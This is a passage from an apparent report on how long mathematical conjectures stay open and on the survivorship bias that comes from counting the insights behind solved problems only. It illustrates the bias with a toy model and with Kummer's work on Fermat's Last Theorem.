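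As a separate check on whether progress had sped up, Kang and colleagues looked at how long the conjectures on their list had stayed open and found no significant change since 1960. But the conjectures aren't all independent. By this report's count, six of the about 60 come from the work on Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture, including the modularity conjecture and Thurston's conjecture, so one line of research can add several entries within a few years.

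### What solved problems leave out

Like Arbesman and Courtland, Kang and colleagues used only solved conjectures, which biases their sample towards those solved quickly. Half of the conjectures on their list were solved within 33 years (own calculation), compared with Bergal's half-life of 117 years.

Insight counts taken only from solved problems are biased low, because problems that need fewer insights tend to be solved sooner. Suppose many problems need between one and ten insights, with each number equally common, and each problem's insights must come in order, at an average of one every 25 years. After a century, about 40 per cent of the problems will be solved. The solved problems will have needed three insights on average, and the unsolved ones will need about seven (own arithmetic). A historian who studied only the solved problems would conclude that hard problems usually take about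 three insights, when the average for all of them is five and a half.

Failed approaches also disappear from the final count. After Kummer proved Fermat's Last Theorem for many exponents, a mathematician in 1860 might have thought that the full proof needed just one more idea of the same kind. The eventual proof took a different route, although some of its tools grew out of Kummer's work. While a problem is unsolved, nobody can tell which of today's insights will be part of the solution and which, like Kummer's, will be valuable for other reasons but not enough to solve it.
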